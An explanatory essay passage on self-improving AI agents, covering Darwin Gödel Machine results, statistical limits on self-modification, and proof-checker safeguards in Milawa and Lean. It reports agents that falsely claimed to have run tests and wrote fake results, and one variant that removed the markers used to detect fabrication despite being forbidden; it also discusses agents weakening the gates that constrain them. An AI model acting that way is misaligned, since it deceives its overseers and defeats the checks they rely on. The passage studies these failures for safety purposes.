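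Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without the archive, or without agents that modify themselves, did worse. The improvements carried over when an agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran on o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead.

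Some changes improved a score without improving the behaviour the score was supposed to measure. Sakana AI found that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, and wrote false records of the results. In some cases, an agent later read its own false record and treated its code as tested. The researchers then scored the system on avoiding such fabrication and asked it to improve its score. Many of the resulting changes reduced the problem, but one variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fabrication, although its instructions forbade this.

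The researchers caught the trick because the archive records every change. A protected layer like the one Wu and colleagues require would have kept the markers out of the agent's reach, but the score would still have been an incomplete description of honest tool use. The Darwin Gödel Machine guarantees nothing about goals. It provides a history of scores and code that people can inspect, and how useful that history is for safety depends on whether they can understand it.

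A high score also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be good at improving itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that better coding agents will usually be better at self-improvement, since rewriting a coding agent is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between coding ability and the ability to self-improve, and rates an agent by the scores of its descendants instead. This is closer to the comparison that the original Gödel machine had to make. The method found better coding agents in less time, but it still relies on benchmark scores.

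Other successors let the agent change more of its own design, or change it at more times. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its language model and the rules for managing its archive fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also let the agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. That may speed up improvement, but it leaves less of the system outside the agent's control.

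### Improvements that destroy the ability to learn

An agent can correctly prove that each change raises its immediate utility and still make a harmful series of changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns from examples and also changes the set of rules it can learn. The agent makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility.

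Suppose the greenhouse agent predicts from a day's temperature whether a plant will wilt. It calculates a polynomial in the temperature and predicts wilting if the result is positive. A polynomial of degree d can produce any pattern of yes and no on d + 1 different temperatures. If the agent has records for 50 days, each at a different temperature, a polynomial of degree 49 can fit them perfectly, even if somebody made up the wilting results by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will predict correctly tomorrow.

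The VC dimension of a set of rules, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every pattern. Some sample size is large enough for reliable learning, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this number is finite. Wang and colleagues apply this classical result to the set of all rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. Reliable learning remains guaranteed exactly when that whole set has a finite VC dimension.

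Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version that can use only one fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a long series of such versions may together use every possible rule. The agent can then still fit any record by choosing among the versions.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can destroy the guarantee through changes that each raise its utility. In their construction, utility includes a bonus for being able to represent more rules. The agent can always find a change that adds rules without making the fit worse, so it proves each change worthwhile and keeps modifying itself forever. The result does not refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, because his target theorem compares utility over the rest of the machine's life, and a sound proof of it would have to count the later losses from bad predictions.

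Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. First, the rules the new version can learn must belong to a collection of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed in advance. Second, the new version's error rate on separate validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most by which measured and true error rates are likely to differ for any rule in the collection. The old and new measurements may each be wrong by ε, so this margin ensures that the true error rate falls by at least τ. If the agent begins with an error rate of 0.30, the best rule in the collection has an error rate of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

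This protects the agent's ability to learn if new data come from the same source as the old. It does not constrain the agent's goal, since an agent with a bad goal can also learn well. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn.

If a gate blocks a change that would increase an agent's utility, the agent may have a reason to weaken the gate, so the gates themselves need protection. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring that every change to the gates preserve the limit on the agent's rules. They do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

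### Proof checkers and the axioms they report

Some proof checkers already combine replaceable parts with a protected one. Milawa, discussed under *trustworthy automated philosophy*, is a theorem prover that starts with a small verifier. A user can replace this verifier with one that accepts proofs in a more powerful language, after proving that every theorem the new verifier accepts also has a proof that the old one would accept.

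Löb's theorem does not block this step, because the user has to prove only a statement about which proofs exist, not that whatever the old verifier accepts is true. If □φ means that the old verifier would accept some proof of φ, and □′φ means the same for the new verifier, the statement to prove is □′φ → □φ. The user also does not have to prove anything about how the new verifier might later be replaced, because a protected layer that no verifier can change handles every replacement.

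Fallenstein thinks such a layer might suit an AI system that helps programmers with routine work, but not one that acts in the world, because it ties the agent to a single architecture. An agent with a protected layer might also build a second machine without one, just as the agent with the log could hire a technician. Milawa guarantees that later verifiers add no new theorems, but it has no goal to preserve.

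Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use, makes a different kind of check easy. Its command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, whether directly or through other results and definitions. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, another lets equivalent statements count as equal, and the third concerns objects grouped together as equivalent. If an author has left a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`.

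An author can also add an axiom in a single line, and Lean will accept any valid proof that uses it. If someone added ¬Con(PA), for example, a proof based on it would contain no faulty step, but ¬Con(PA) would appear in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

This list matters more when an AI system writes the proofs, because they may be longer than anyone will read. The AI system then acts as the suggester, and the designers need a verifier that restricts the axioms as well as checking the steps. The verifier can reject any proof that relies on an axiom outside an approved list. The designers should run this check separately from the files the AI system wrote, because Lean files can contain code that changes how Lean processes them.

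For a self-improving agent, such a check would confirm that a proof of the target theorem uses only axioms from the theory T the designers chose. The designers would still have to judge whether those axioms are true and read the definitions in the theorem, because a list of axioms doesn't show whether the definitions are right. An AI system that defined EU(o, a) as 1 for every observation and action could prove the target theorem for any rewrite without adding an axiom.
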